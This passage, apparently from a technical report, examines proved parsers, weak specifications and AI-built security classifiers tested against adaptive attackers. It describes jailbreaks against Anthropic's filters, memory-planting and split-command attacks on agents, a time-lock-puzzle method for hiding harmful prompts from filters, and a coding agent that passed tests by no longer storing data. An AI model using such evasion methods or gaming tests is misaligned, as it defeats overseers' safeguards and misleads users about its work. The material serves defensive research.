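The model had five attempts at each format and produced a description that passed all the tests for 9 of the 20. The researchers traced the failures on the other 11 mainly to Wireshark, which often accepts messages that break the standard. After two researchers corrected the labels by hand, the model had a passing description for all 20. The second result is weaker evidence of the model's ability, because people changed the tests after the descriptions had failed them. The need for corrections also shows that a team can't automate the labelling just by borrowing an existing tool.

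Ramananandro describes a successor, AutoParse, which was still in progress and starts from an existing program. A model gathers the scattered parsing code into one function, writes a 3D description that matches the function's behavior in tests, and replaces the function with the proved parser. This solves the problem of fitting new code into an old system, but the labels now come from the old parser, so its mistakes can end up in the specification. Fakhoury and colleagues had warned against blindly matching a legacy tool.

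### A message with a length field

Suppose the first byte of a message gives the length *n* of the text that follows. The program has received *L* bytes, numbered from 0 to *L* − 1. "Never read beyond the buffer" then means that the program reads byte *i* only if 0 ≤ *i* < *L*. This check is enough:

```
if L < 1:        reject
n = byte 0
if n > L - 1:    reject
read bytes 1 to n
```

The program reads byte 0 only if *L* is at least 1. After the second test, *n* is at most *L* − 1, so the last byte the program reads is inside the buffer. Without that test, an attacker could send 5 bytes with *n* = 200, and the program would read 196 bytes of memory past the end of the buffer, which might include a password.

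The first test is needed because computers often store lengths as unsigned integers, for which 0 − 1 wraps round to a huge number. Without the first test, the second would then pass any *n*. An engineer might drop the first test as a formality, but a proof checker would reject the resulting code. EverParse's C code makes the same kind of comparison before it reads a field, to check that the field fits in the remaining bytes.

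EverParse proves that the generated program never reads beyond the buffer and that it accepts every well-formed message. The first property is useful only with the second, because a program that rejected every message would also never read beyond the buffer.

Suppose the message consists of the number 25 and the text "Pay the new account today". It is 26 bytes long and *n* is 25, so both tests correctly pass. The parser has done what the proof guarantees, even if a fraudster wrote the text to make a clerk redirect a payment.

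### How well models write proved code

In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean and asked general-purpose models to write both the program and the proof. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of the steps. VeriContest, a benchmark of 946 programming-contest problems published in May 2026, measured program writing and proof writing separately.

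| Benchmark | What the model had to write | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, Dafny | Program and proof | 82% |
| Vericoding, Verus | Program and proof | 44% |
| Vericoding, Lean | Program and proof | 27% |
| VeriContest, GPT-5.5 | Program only | 92% |
| VeriContest, GPT-5.5 | Proof for a given program | 14% |

The Lean set included thousands of tasks that the other two lacked, so the first three rows are only a rough comparison of the languages. The last two rows show that a model could be very good at programming and still poor at proof. That changed in October 2026, when *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* reported a solution to the benchmark.

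By then, verification work had also moved from benchmark problems to real software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a verification firm, had Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Claude wrote the specifications from the libraries' fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs.

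The work exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, and another in libexpat, a widely used parser. A proof has to cover inputs as large as the image decoder's, which fuzz tests rarely try.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Code system had proved security properties of the encryption library behind the messaging app Signal. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), this took four weeks, and human experts reviewed every specification. On a smaller job, Inc. Russia reports that a university team's tool verified the Signal protocol in half a day for under $500, when a similar task had earlier taken three specialists five months.

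Most benchmarks give the model a specification that someone else has written. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) points out that a model can be good at writing specifications and at meeting other people's without doing well when it has to write a specification and then meet it.

### Wrong and weak specifications

For 7 of the 20 internet formats, EverParse's developers had already written descriptions by hand. Fakhoury and colleagues used the solver to compare these with the model's. In two pairs, the descriptions were equivalent. In three, the developers had made the mistake. One of their descriptions lacked a limit on a length field, and two made a field too short. In the other two pairs, for TCP and IPv4, the model had left out constraints that the developers included, and no test had caught the omissions. EverParse would have produced a valid proof for all of these descriptions,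 including the five faulty ones.

Two descriptions can pass the same tests without being equivalent. For eight formats, the model produced more than one passing description, and for seven of those, at least two of the descriptions handled some message differently.

Other specifications are correct but too weak. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful in their benchmark that a trivial program could satisfy. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a Lean project that proves an important property of compression software: compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that returned its input unchanged would also have that property. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The modified database passed every test, and it could also have been proved correct against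 a specification that left out storage.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that checking code depends heavily on knowing which rule it should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, asked to reason informally about whether code was correct, found 8 of 21 known bugs when given only the code. It found all 21 when the researchers also told it which rule the program was supposed to follow. This hint partly gave the answer away, because the bug broke that very rule. Even so, the model was much better at checking a rule than at working out which rule mattered.

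The usual reply is that people can review a specification properly because it is much shorter than the code. The parsers support the claim about length. EverParse turns the model's 7-line description of UDP, a simple internet protocol, into 158 lines of C. The 99-line description of ICMP, which carries error messages, becomes 1,208 lines. Generated C tends to be wordy, so the difference in length between a specification and a handwritten parser is probably smaller.

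The claim about review is less well supported. The experts' UDP description was the one missing a length limit, and even the corrected version is only 8 lines long. A reviewer can check existing lines far more easily than notice a missing one. For TCP, the model's 45-line description was much quicker to read than the experts' 161-line one, but it contained 3 constraints on field values, compared with the experts' 17.

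The solver found these errors by searching for a message that one description accepted and the other rejected. A second specification, written independently from the same standard, may therefore help more than rereading the first, although both can contain the same mistake. Putting old bugs back into the code is also a useful test, because the specification is too weak if the altered code can still be proved secure. DeepMind reintroduced two bugs that Signal had already fixed, and its system proved the altered code insecure both times, but two bugs are a small sample.

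Letting a model write the specification as well makes review more important. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that this can give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing from another verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to choosing the specification and the assumptions behind it.

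### What surrounds the proved code

A proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates that code faithfully. Anthropic's researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in the compiler for Rust, the language Verus programs are written in. They also found bugs in the Linux component that checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel.

One solution is to prove properties of the compiled program, as Anthropic and DeepMind did. People then don't have to trust the compiler, but they do have to trust a formal description of the machine. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that DeepMind's 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. That is one line in 250, but still a lot to review, and the proof also assumes that the low-level cryptographic components are correct. Anthropic's proofs cover only single-threaded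 programs for one type of processor in a simplified model of Linux.

A program's formal version can also differ from the code that runs. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype for proving which model wrote a reply, exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and working code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not promise that all three agree, so someone has to read the Lean statements by hand.

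Will Wilson, who heads the software-testing company Antithesis, says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and its own tests then found more defects in the code. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but his account fits the other evidence. A team that deploys a proved parser should keep testing the whole system, especially the code that calls the parser and acts on its results.

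### Threats with no formal definition

The Jira add-on should never open a file outside its own folder, and a programmer can state that requirement precisely. A proof that the code meets it would rule out the file-reading flaw, so the company would no longer need a rule to catch requests containing "../../", at least for that add-on.

Nobody can write a similar specification for fraud. Suppose a real supplier changes banks and sends a company the message "Pay the new account today", and an impostor later sends the same message. A program whose only input is the message has to treat both alike, so it is wrong about one of them, and no proof can change that. Persuasion is also hard to specify, because people disagree about where honest argument ends and manipulation begins. For these threats, a defender needs information from outside the message, and usually a classifier or a person to weigh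 it.

The company can still specify what its own software is allowed to do. For example, it could require that the payment system never sends money to a new account until a second employee approves it, and a model could write that system along with a proof that it meets this requirement. The guarantee would hold whatever the fraudster's message contained, but the fraudster could still try to persuade the second employee.

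## Measuring how much of the model's reasoning the artifact keeps

Suppose the message "Pay the new account today" arrives with an invoice and a year of earlier letters from the supplier. A frontier model that reads all of this material might detect that the supplier has always written in French, or that the invoice number repeats an old one, even if nobody listed those warning signs. A classifier built by the same model would respond to them only if its training examples included something similar.

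The generator can reason about an input when it arrives, but the artifact contains only what the generator worked out beforehand about inputs that someone foresaw. How much of the generator's skill the artifact loses depends on how much of it can be written down in advance.

### Stored knowledge and reasoning about a case

Known attack techniques and their variants are easy to store. Examples are the tree of reverse-shell methods that Google's Simula system produces and the path in the Jira rule. Reasoning about a particular case is harder to store because it combines facts that may never have occurred together.

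An artifact can still handle inputs that nobody has seen if it contains a method that works for them. A Sudoku solver can solve a new grid, and the Jira rule matches a request for any file on the server. The artifact has trouble with inputs that need a method the generator didn't supply.

OpenAI describes how this happens in ordinary content moderation. People label thousands of messages under a written policy, and a classifier learns from the similarities among them without receiving the policy. Suppose a gaming forum bans posts about cheating and later allows posts that report a cheater. A model that reads the policy at run time can apply the exception immediately, but a classifier will keep flagging those reports until someone relabels the examples and retrains it.

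### Calculating the retained share

The retained share is the part of the generator's advantage over a simple baseline that the artifact keeps:

retained share = (artifact − baseline) ÷ (generator − baseline).

All three terms are recall on the same test at the same false positive rate. The baseline is whatever the team could use without the generator, such as an existing keyword rule. A share of 1 means that the artifact keeps the whole advantage, and 0 means that the team might as well have kept the old rule. These invented numbers show how much the result can vary:

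| Invented test | Baseline | Generator | Artifact | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known techniques | 40% | 90% | 80% | 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8 |
| New techniques | 20% | 70% | 25% | 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1 |

If nine-tenths of the attacks in a combined test used known techniques, the three recalls would be 38%, 88% and 74.5%, and the share would be 0.73. A team that calculated only this figure would miss the artifact's near-total failure on new techniques.

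The false positive rates have to match because any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more inputs. In the Trident malware study, Gemini had slightly higher recall than the rules it wrote, but more than five times their false positive rate. Those recalls can't go into the formula, both because they come from different samples and because Gemini might have caught less malware than the rules did at the same false positive rate. A fixed rule has no threshold to adjust, so the team should adjust the other detectors to match the rule's false positive rate.

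The share is also unreliable when samples are small. With only 100 new attacks in the invented test, chance could easily turn a share of 0.1 into 0 or 0.3. The share also means little when the generator barely beats the baseline, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

A team can measure the generator's recall without deploying it by running it offline on the held-out test. At $0.009 per verdict, the highest price in Canale's triage study, 5,000 cases would cost $45.

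Published studies rarely report all three numbers. Davidson and colleagues' experiment with sorting software flaws comes close. Synthetic data raised a small model's accuracy from 40% to 65%, while the generator scored 70%. If the 40% is taken as the baseline, the share is 25 ÷ 30, or about 0.83. The experiment measured accuracy rather than recall, and the categories were all known in advance, so it resembles the first row of the invented table.

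### Programs that beat the model that wrote them

The retained share can also exceed 1. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write Python programs that play text-based games. A finished program chooses every move without calling a model.

Gemini writes a program to play the game, then revises the code based on whether the program's moves were legal and what reward it earned. The system keeps many versions and divides its effort between improving the best ones and trying different approaches. A version that makes an illegal move scores 0, and any other version scores 0.5 plus half its reward, which runs from 0 to 1. The system could make up to 256 revisions per game and made about 89 on average.

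Lou and colleagues compared the programs with several models on 16 one-player games:

| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 0.635 |

The programs did much better than the model that wrote them, so the retained share is above 1 for any baseline worse than that model. Gemini had to choose each live move without being able to test it, whereas each program was selected from dozens of tested versions. The programs also cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640.

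The lead over GPT-5.2 is less certain. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 did better on five games, worse on three and tied on eight, and the researchers ran it only five times per game.

Each program played the game it was written for, so the test had no equivalent of a new attack technique. Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of this experiment because good play depends on the opponent's strategy, and working that out often requires a search during the game. They also excluded nine games based on free conversation from the whole study. Attackers are opponents and often use conversation, so the omitted games are the ones most like security work.

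For two-player games, Gemini wrote a smaller program that only checks whether a move is legal. Across 145 games, including chess, every move in the test rounds was legal. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose the moves itself, while the program rejected illegal ones, and it had the better record against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 games. The program contained all of a game's rules, but judging the opponent still required a model at run time.

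### Fixed rules against a policy that a model reads

A security experiment shows a similar division. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HARD, a system that protects an AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools such as a command line. A general model analyses successful attacks and improves either a set of pattern-matching rules that block tool calls before they run or a written policy that is added to the agent's instructions.

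The rules are a narrow defender, but the policy isn't, because the agent's own model has to read and apply it at run time. The comparison is therefore between conclusions fixed in advance and general guidance that a model interprets for each task.

The researchers used about half the attack tasks to develop the defences and the other half for testing. The table gives the percentage of test attacks that succeeded:

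| Attack | No defence | Rules alone | Policy alone | Policy plus rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed harmful request | 66.3 | 53.0 | 16.9 | 12.1 |
| False instructions planted in the agent's memory | 63.9 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 13.9 |
| Request rewritten after each failed attempt | 36.1 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 26.5 |
| Attack spread over several messages | 30.9 | 26.5 | 4.8 | 12.1 |

The attacks in the first two rows do not adapt to the defence, and combining the two defences worked best against them. The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for the combination, such as 15.4% instead of 12.1% for fixed requests, but it still performs best. Against planted memories, rules alone worked about as well as the policy. They did much worse against harmful requests, which share fewer recognisable patterns.

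Against attacks spread over several messages, the rules mostly overfitted to the development tasks. After five rounds of development, the 97 rules cut the attack success rate on those tasks from 36.6% to 23.2%, or by about 11 attacks out of 82. On the test tasks, they cut it from 28.9% to 26.5%, or by two attacks out of 83.

In one of these attacks, the attacker assembled a forbidden command from harmless-looking pieces over several messages. None of the rules matched, because they depended on the command's name, which never appeared in full. An agent given only the policy recognised that the pieces formed the command and refused.

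The agent that had both defences carried out the command. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the rules had weakened the policy during development. HARD sent failures with an obvious pattern to the rule writer, so the policy writer had fewer cases to draw general principles from. This is a plausible warning for teams that develop two defences together, but the evidence is weak. The rates of 4.8% and 12.1% represent 4 and 10 successful attacks. The policy alone also did better on the test tasks than on its development tasks, where 11.0% of attacks succeeded, which suggests that chance had a large effect.

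The policy's advantage nearly disappeared when the attacker could rewrite a request after each attempt. The policy alone let through 27.7% of attacks and the combination 26.5%, a difference of one attack. An attacker can also word a request to fit a policy's exceptions. In one case, the agent searched for programs with special privileges because the attacker's request described the search as an authorised audit, which the policy allowed. A fixed rule blocked the same search.

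The results also depend on which general model writes the defence. When GPT-5.5 wrote it, the success rate of memory attacks fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the agent's score on the user's own tasks during those attacks fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. Measuring only the attack success rate would have made this defence look successful.

### Reasoning over a policy against a trained classifier

The most direct comparison would test a classifier and a reasoning model on the same messages under the same policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) comes close. In its hardest test, a model received several policies at once and had to label each message correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of messages, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 and 32.5% for the open model that OpenAI turned into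 the safeguard model.

Training a model to apply policies clearly helped, but all the models in that comparison read the policies at run time. OpenAI says trained classifiers can still do better but gives no score for them, so readers can't calculate from the report what share of the model's reasoning the classifiers keep.

OpenAI's statement is still useful evidence that reasoning at run time doesn't always work better. When a policy is stable and has plenty of examples, a classifier may learn its boundary more accurately than a reasoning model can infer it from the policy's text. However, OpenAI describes the examples used to train its traditional classifiers as manually curated. A classifier trained only on a general model's labels might not do as well, because it would also learn the model's mistakes.

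### A limit on fast filters

In at least one setting, no amount of preparation can replace reasoning at run time. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters that read each prompt before a language model does. The filter's makers can query the model as much as they like during training, but the finished filter has to run much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues proved that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from innocent ones.

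A time-lock puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which making a puzzle is fast but solving it takes a long series of steps that many processors can't share. In the standard version, the maker picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n*, a starting number *r* and a number of steps *t*. The solution is

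*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. A solver squares *r*, takes the remainder, squares that, and so on *t* times. Each step needs the result of the one before. The maker knows *p* and *q*, and can use them to shrink the exponent:

*e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and the solution is *r*^*e* mod *n*.

For example, if *p* = 5, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, then *n* is 55 and the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 can be replaced by 24, its remainder after division by 40. Both 2^1,024 and 2^24 leave a remainder of 16 when divided by 55. The shortcut saves little here, but if *t* is a billion and the primes are hundreds of digits long, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications while everyone else needs a billion.

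The proof uses the puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts the request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. With some extra disguise for *n*, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
2. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely words. The attacker runs a small, harmless text generator but replaces its random numbers with those bits. The output might be an ordinary question about gardening.
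3. The target model works backwards from the words to recover the bits. It then solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.
4. The filter can recover the bits too, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, the bits look just like those behind an innocent prompt. A filter that could tell the difference would have broken the puzzle or the encryption.

If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the same method defeats filters that have far more computing time, and the proof needs a weaker assumption. Ball and colleagues show that the method also works against filters that rewrite prompts, if the hidden message is encoded robustly enough to survive the edits.

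The target model is contrived, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. Ordinary chatbots don't decode their users' word choices and then square a number a billion times. But they argue that security flaws that once looked artificial have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. That is a fair reason to distrust any claim that an outside filter can make every possible model safe. However, the theorem doesn't estimate how many harmful prompts a good filter would miss on an existing chatbot.

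The theorem also has little bearing on most defenders in computer security. It concerns prompts that do harm because the guarded model spends a long time decoding them. A reverse shell or a request for a forbidden file needs no such decoding to do harm, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast and accurate detector for either.

### Whether the assumption still holds

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems overturned several long-standing assumptions about hard problems, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note that the new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential and that a weaker version of the hypothesis remains plausible. The filtering theorem does not rely on either version. Its standard puzzle depends on repeated squaring having no shortcut for anyone who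 doesn't know the primes. Researchers still use that assumption, for example in one result of *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (November 2026).

A more serious doubt arose on December 2, when US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The details are secret. But according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

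RSA encryption uses the same kind of number as the standard puzzle, a product of two large primes. Any person or filter that could find the primes quickly could take the maker's shortcut. If a new method only made finding them somewhat faster, an attacker could choose larger primes. An efficient method would break this version of the puzzle, as a large quantum computer would.

*Time-Lock Puzzles from Lattices*, by Agrawal, Malavolta and Zhang, builds another version of the puzzle from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. This version may also resist quantum computers. Anthropic published AI-discovered results on lattices on November 30. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the company said the results lowered its confidence in lattices with extra algebraic structure and raised its confidence in those without it. Ball and colleagues also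 discuss basing their proof on time-lock puzzles in general. The assumption therefore remains plausible, although the RSA version is less secure than it seemed when they wrote.

### What makes reasoning easy to store

Three features of a job seem to predict a high retained share, although the evidence comes from only a few experiments.

Narrow inputs help because the generator can prepare for nearly everything that might arrive. A legal-move checker receives a board and a move, and a parser receives a message in a fixed format. The filtering theorem supports this indirectly, because its hidden request has to fit into the random choices behind an innocent prompt, which requires a great many possible prompts. A form field that accepts one of ten values carries just over three bits of information, while a secure RSA-style puzzle needs thousands.

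It also helps if someone can list the attack techniques. Reverse shells have enough recurring fragments that a model of short word sequences did as well as more complex embedding models in Google's tests. Performance can drop sharply when the attacks or their setting fall outside the list. Attention Tracker's AUROC fell from 0.97 on short prompts to 0.57 on long tool results, and Canale's pipeline missed most attacks of types its rules had not been tuned on.

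Checks that are easy to run let the generator test many versions and keep the best. The game programs outperformed the model that wrote them because the game reported every illegal move and the final reward. Amazon's rule writer has no check as reliable for a flaw that nobody has exploited yet. DNA screening is even harder to check, since testing whether a redesigned toxin works would require making it.

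Payment fraud has none of these features. The message can say anything, new pretexts are easy to invent, and the company may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the real supplier complains. A classifier can still catch familiar scams, but its recall on those poorly predicts how well it will catch new ones.

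## Testing a fixed defender against an attacker who adapts

If a classifier blocks a fraudster's message, the fraudster can reword it and send it again. A fixed test set doesn't include these second attempts. Most of the people who wrote its attacks had never encountered the classifier, so the score measures how well the classifier handles attackers who weren't trying to beat it.

The builders of a frozen defender also have to finalize it before the attacker chooses an attack. The attacker can then send inputs, learn which ones pass and change the ones that don't.

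*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, against both fixed and adaptive attacks. The classifier protected an agent built on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One test used harmful prompts prepared in advance. In the other two, an automated attacker rewrote its prompts after seeing the agent's responses, with a fixed number of queries for each harmful goal.

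| Attack | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared in advance | 25.6% | 8.2% | 68% |
| First adaptive attacker | 50.0% | 39.9% | 20% |
| Second adaptive attacker | 98.0% | 97.9% | under 1% |

The adaptive attacks were stronger even without a filter, so the last column gives the fairer comparison. A team that ran only the first test would have expected the filter to stop two-thirds of otherwise successful attacks. The size of the drop also depends on the guarded model. With two other models as the agent, the filter removed about 5% and 45% of the first adaptive attacker's successes.

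### Measuring the attacker's effort

Three measures take account of repeated attempts. The first is the share of attacks that succeed within a query budget. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A filter that catches 95% of attacks would then let at least one through within five attempts 23% of the time, and within 100 attempts more than 99% of the time.

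Real attempts are not independent, because a fixed rule always gives the same verdict on an identical input and some attacks are much harder to disguise than others. In Canale's triage test, the first-attempt success rate was 22%. The formula predicts that this would rise to 86% after eight attempts, but the measured figure was 56%. An attacker who learns quickly could do better than the formula predicts. A team therefore has to run the repeated attempts and report the attempt budget with the result.

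Hours to first bypass measures how much skilled effort it takes to get past the defender, which helps a team decide how often to update it, but the result depends on who attacks, which tools they use and how much feedback they get. For an automated attacker, cost in dollars is more informative.

Counting bypasses per thousand attempts makes it possible to compare defenders that faced different amounts of testing. But the rate falls if many participants waste their attempts, and it doesn't measure the damage after a bypass. An attacker who finds a reliable method can reuse it without repeating the search.

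Defenders also differ in how much feedback they give an attacker. When a chatbot filter blocks a message, it reveals its verdict to the sender. Google's reverse-shell classifier opens a ticket for an analyst, so the intruder learns nothing directly. A test that shows the attacker every verdict is therefore fairly realistic for the chatbot filter but harsher than real conditions for the classifier.

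### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's chatbot filters have had some of the most extensive adaptive testing of any defender trained on synthetic data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

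A model without the usual safety training wrote questions across these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers had other examples translated, paraphrased or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also had a model invent new attacks, and they added harmless questions collected from contractors. The permitted half of the list was essential for limiting refusals of harmless questions.

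The researchers used this data to fine-tune two language models. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the chatbot's reply, updating its score after every token so the system can stop the reply partway through.

Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a success. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions, even with only half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine described jailbreaks that got answers to more than six questions at that level of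 detail.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter that blocks that much will be hard to get past even if it is bad at recognising weapons questions, so the 3,000 hours of testing are weak evidence of how well a usable filter would hold up.

An improved version of the prototype raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant. But this version covered only chemical weapons. When the improved method covered the prototype's wider list, its false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%. In tests of the chemical-weapons version, automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them.

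In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a system guarded in the same way. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it over a week, during which Anthropic did not change the classifiers. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

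The participants had more than 300,000 chats with the system, so one universal jailbreak amounts to about 0.003 per thousand chats. That rate understates the risk, because the person who found the jailbreak could have used it on every question. The test conditions favoured the attackers, however. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real weapons-maker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic could also have investigated users who repeatedly set off the filters, and repaired the filters during the week.

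### The January 2026 successor

Further testing showed that the original design was vulnerable because its two classifiers judged the prompt and the reply separately. Attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. These methods also made the guarded model less capable, and two of them lowered its accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% and 32%. Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers could probably find methods that reduced the model's capability less.

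They replaced the prompt and reply filters with an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. This more than halved the rate of serious bypasses but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they added a cheap first stage called a linear probe, which uses numbers the guarded model already computes while writing its reply:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*.

Each *a* is one of the model's internal values, each *w* is a weight learned in training, and *b* is a constant. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would take about 8 billion. During training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one unusual word would not trigger the probe.

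In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. The researchers compared this system with three earlier designs. They counted a bypass as serious if a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

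| System | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Per thousand attempts | Computing cost, original = 100 | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the original design. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4. Its refusal rate over a month of real traffic was 0.05%, which is much lower than the 0.38% reported for the earlier chemical-weapons version but closer to the 0.073% that the researchers measured for their own copy of the original design.

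Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one serious bypass, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence of low cost but weaker evidence of greater robustness. If the final system were no more robust than the original, we would expect about 3.7 serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none.

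The result also depends on who the attackers are. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-classifier version without finding a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to every question. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes a later, automated attack that was much more successful. Tested on 25 harmful biology questions, it got 92% to 100% of its queries past Anthropic's deployed classifier on three Claude models. The attack reduced the guarded models' capability by less than 5%, so a well-resourced attacker could get past the filters and still receive nearly full-quality help.

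These filters perform a narrow task, but both rely on language models. The separate classifier is a small language model, and the probe can't work without the general model it guards. Because the probe is tied to that model's internal values, guarding a new model requires a new probe.

### CAITLYN and its one update

Some systems use the generator again after each bypass. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that protects AI agents from prompt injection. Language-model agents study attacks that got through and write new "defense skills", which are small scripts that look for patterns in text. A separate program tests each script before deployment. The scripts are narrow defenders that run without a model, but the full system also uses a language model to check text at run time.

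In the main experiment, the agents made 77 attempts to write rules for a set of 200 new attacks. They produced 24 scripts, and four remained after a filter removed overly broad rules. On one of the protected agents, those four cut the attack success rate from 77.0% to 38.5%. Half of the 200 attacks had been available for developing the rules, so the result doesn't measure performance on unseen attacks alone. Nearly all the improvement came from three of the nine attack families.

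Liang and colleagues then gave a language model the source code of the four scripts and asked it to rewrite 113 attacks that the system had blocked. The model had five attempts at each attack, and its only feedback was whether the text passed. It got 38 attacks (33.6%) through.

That percentage depends heavily on the test's requirement that a rewritten attack keep its original target, such as a web address belonging to the attacker. In 50 cases the scripts matched the target itself, so no permitted rewrite could succeed. A real attacker could often register a new address. The rewriter succeeded in 60% of the other 63 attacks, which may be a better guide to what an unrestricted attacker could do.

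Liang and colleagues gave the 38 successful rewrites back to the generating agents, which wrote one new script that caught them all. But the system accepts a new script only if it matches every attack example supplied, so catching all 38 is little evidence that the script would catch new rewrites. The researchers report no further round of attacks on the updated rules.

The update also raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%. The published rates are all consistent with a pool of 250 harmless inputs, in which case false alarms rose from one to five. That is a small sample, but repeated increases of this size would matter, since five of them would bring the rate above 8%.

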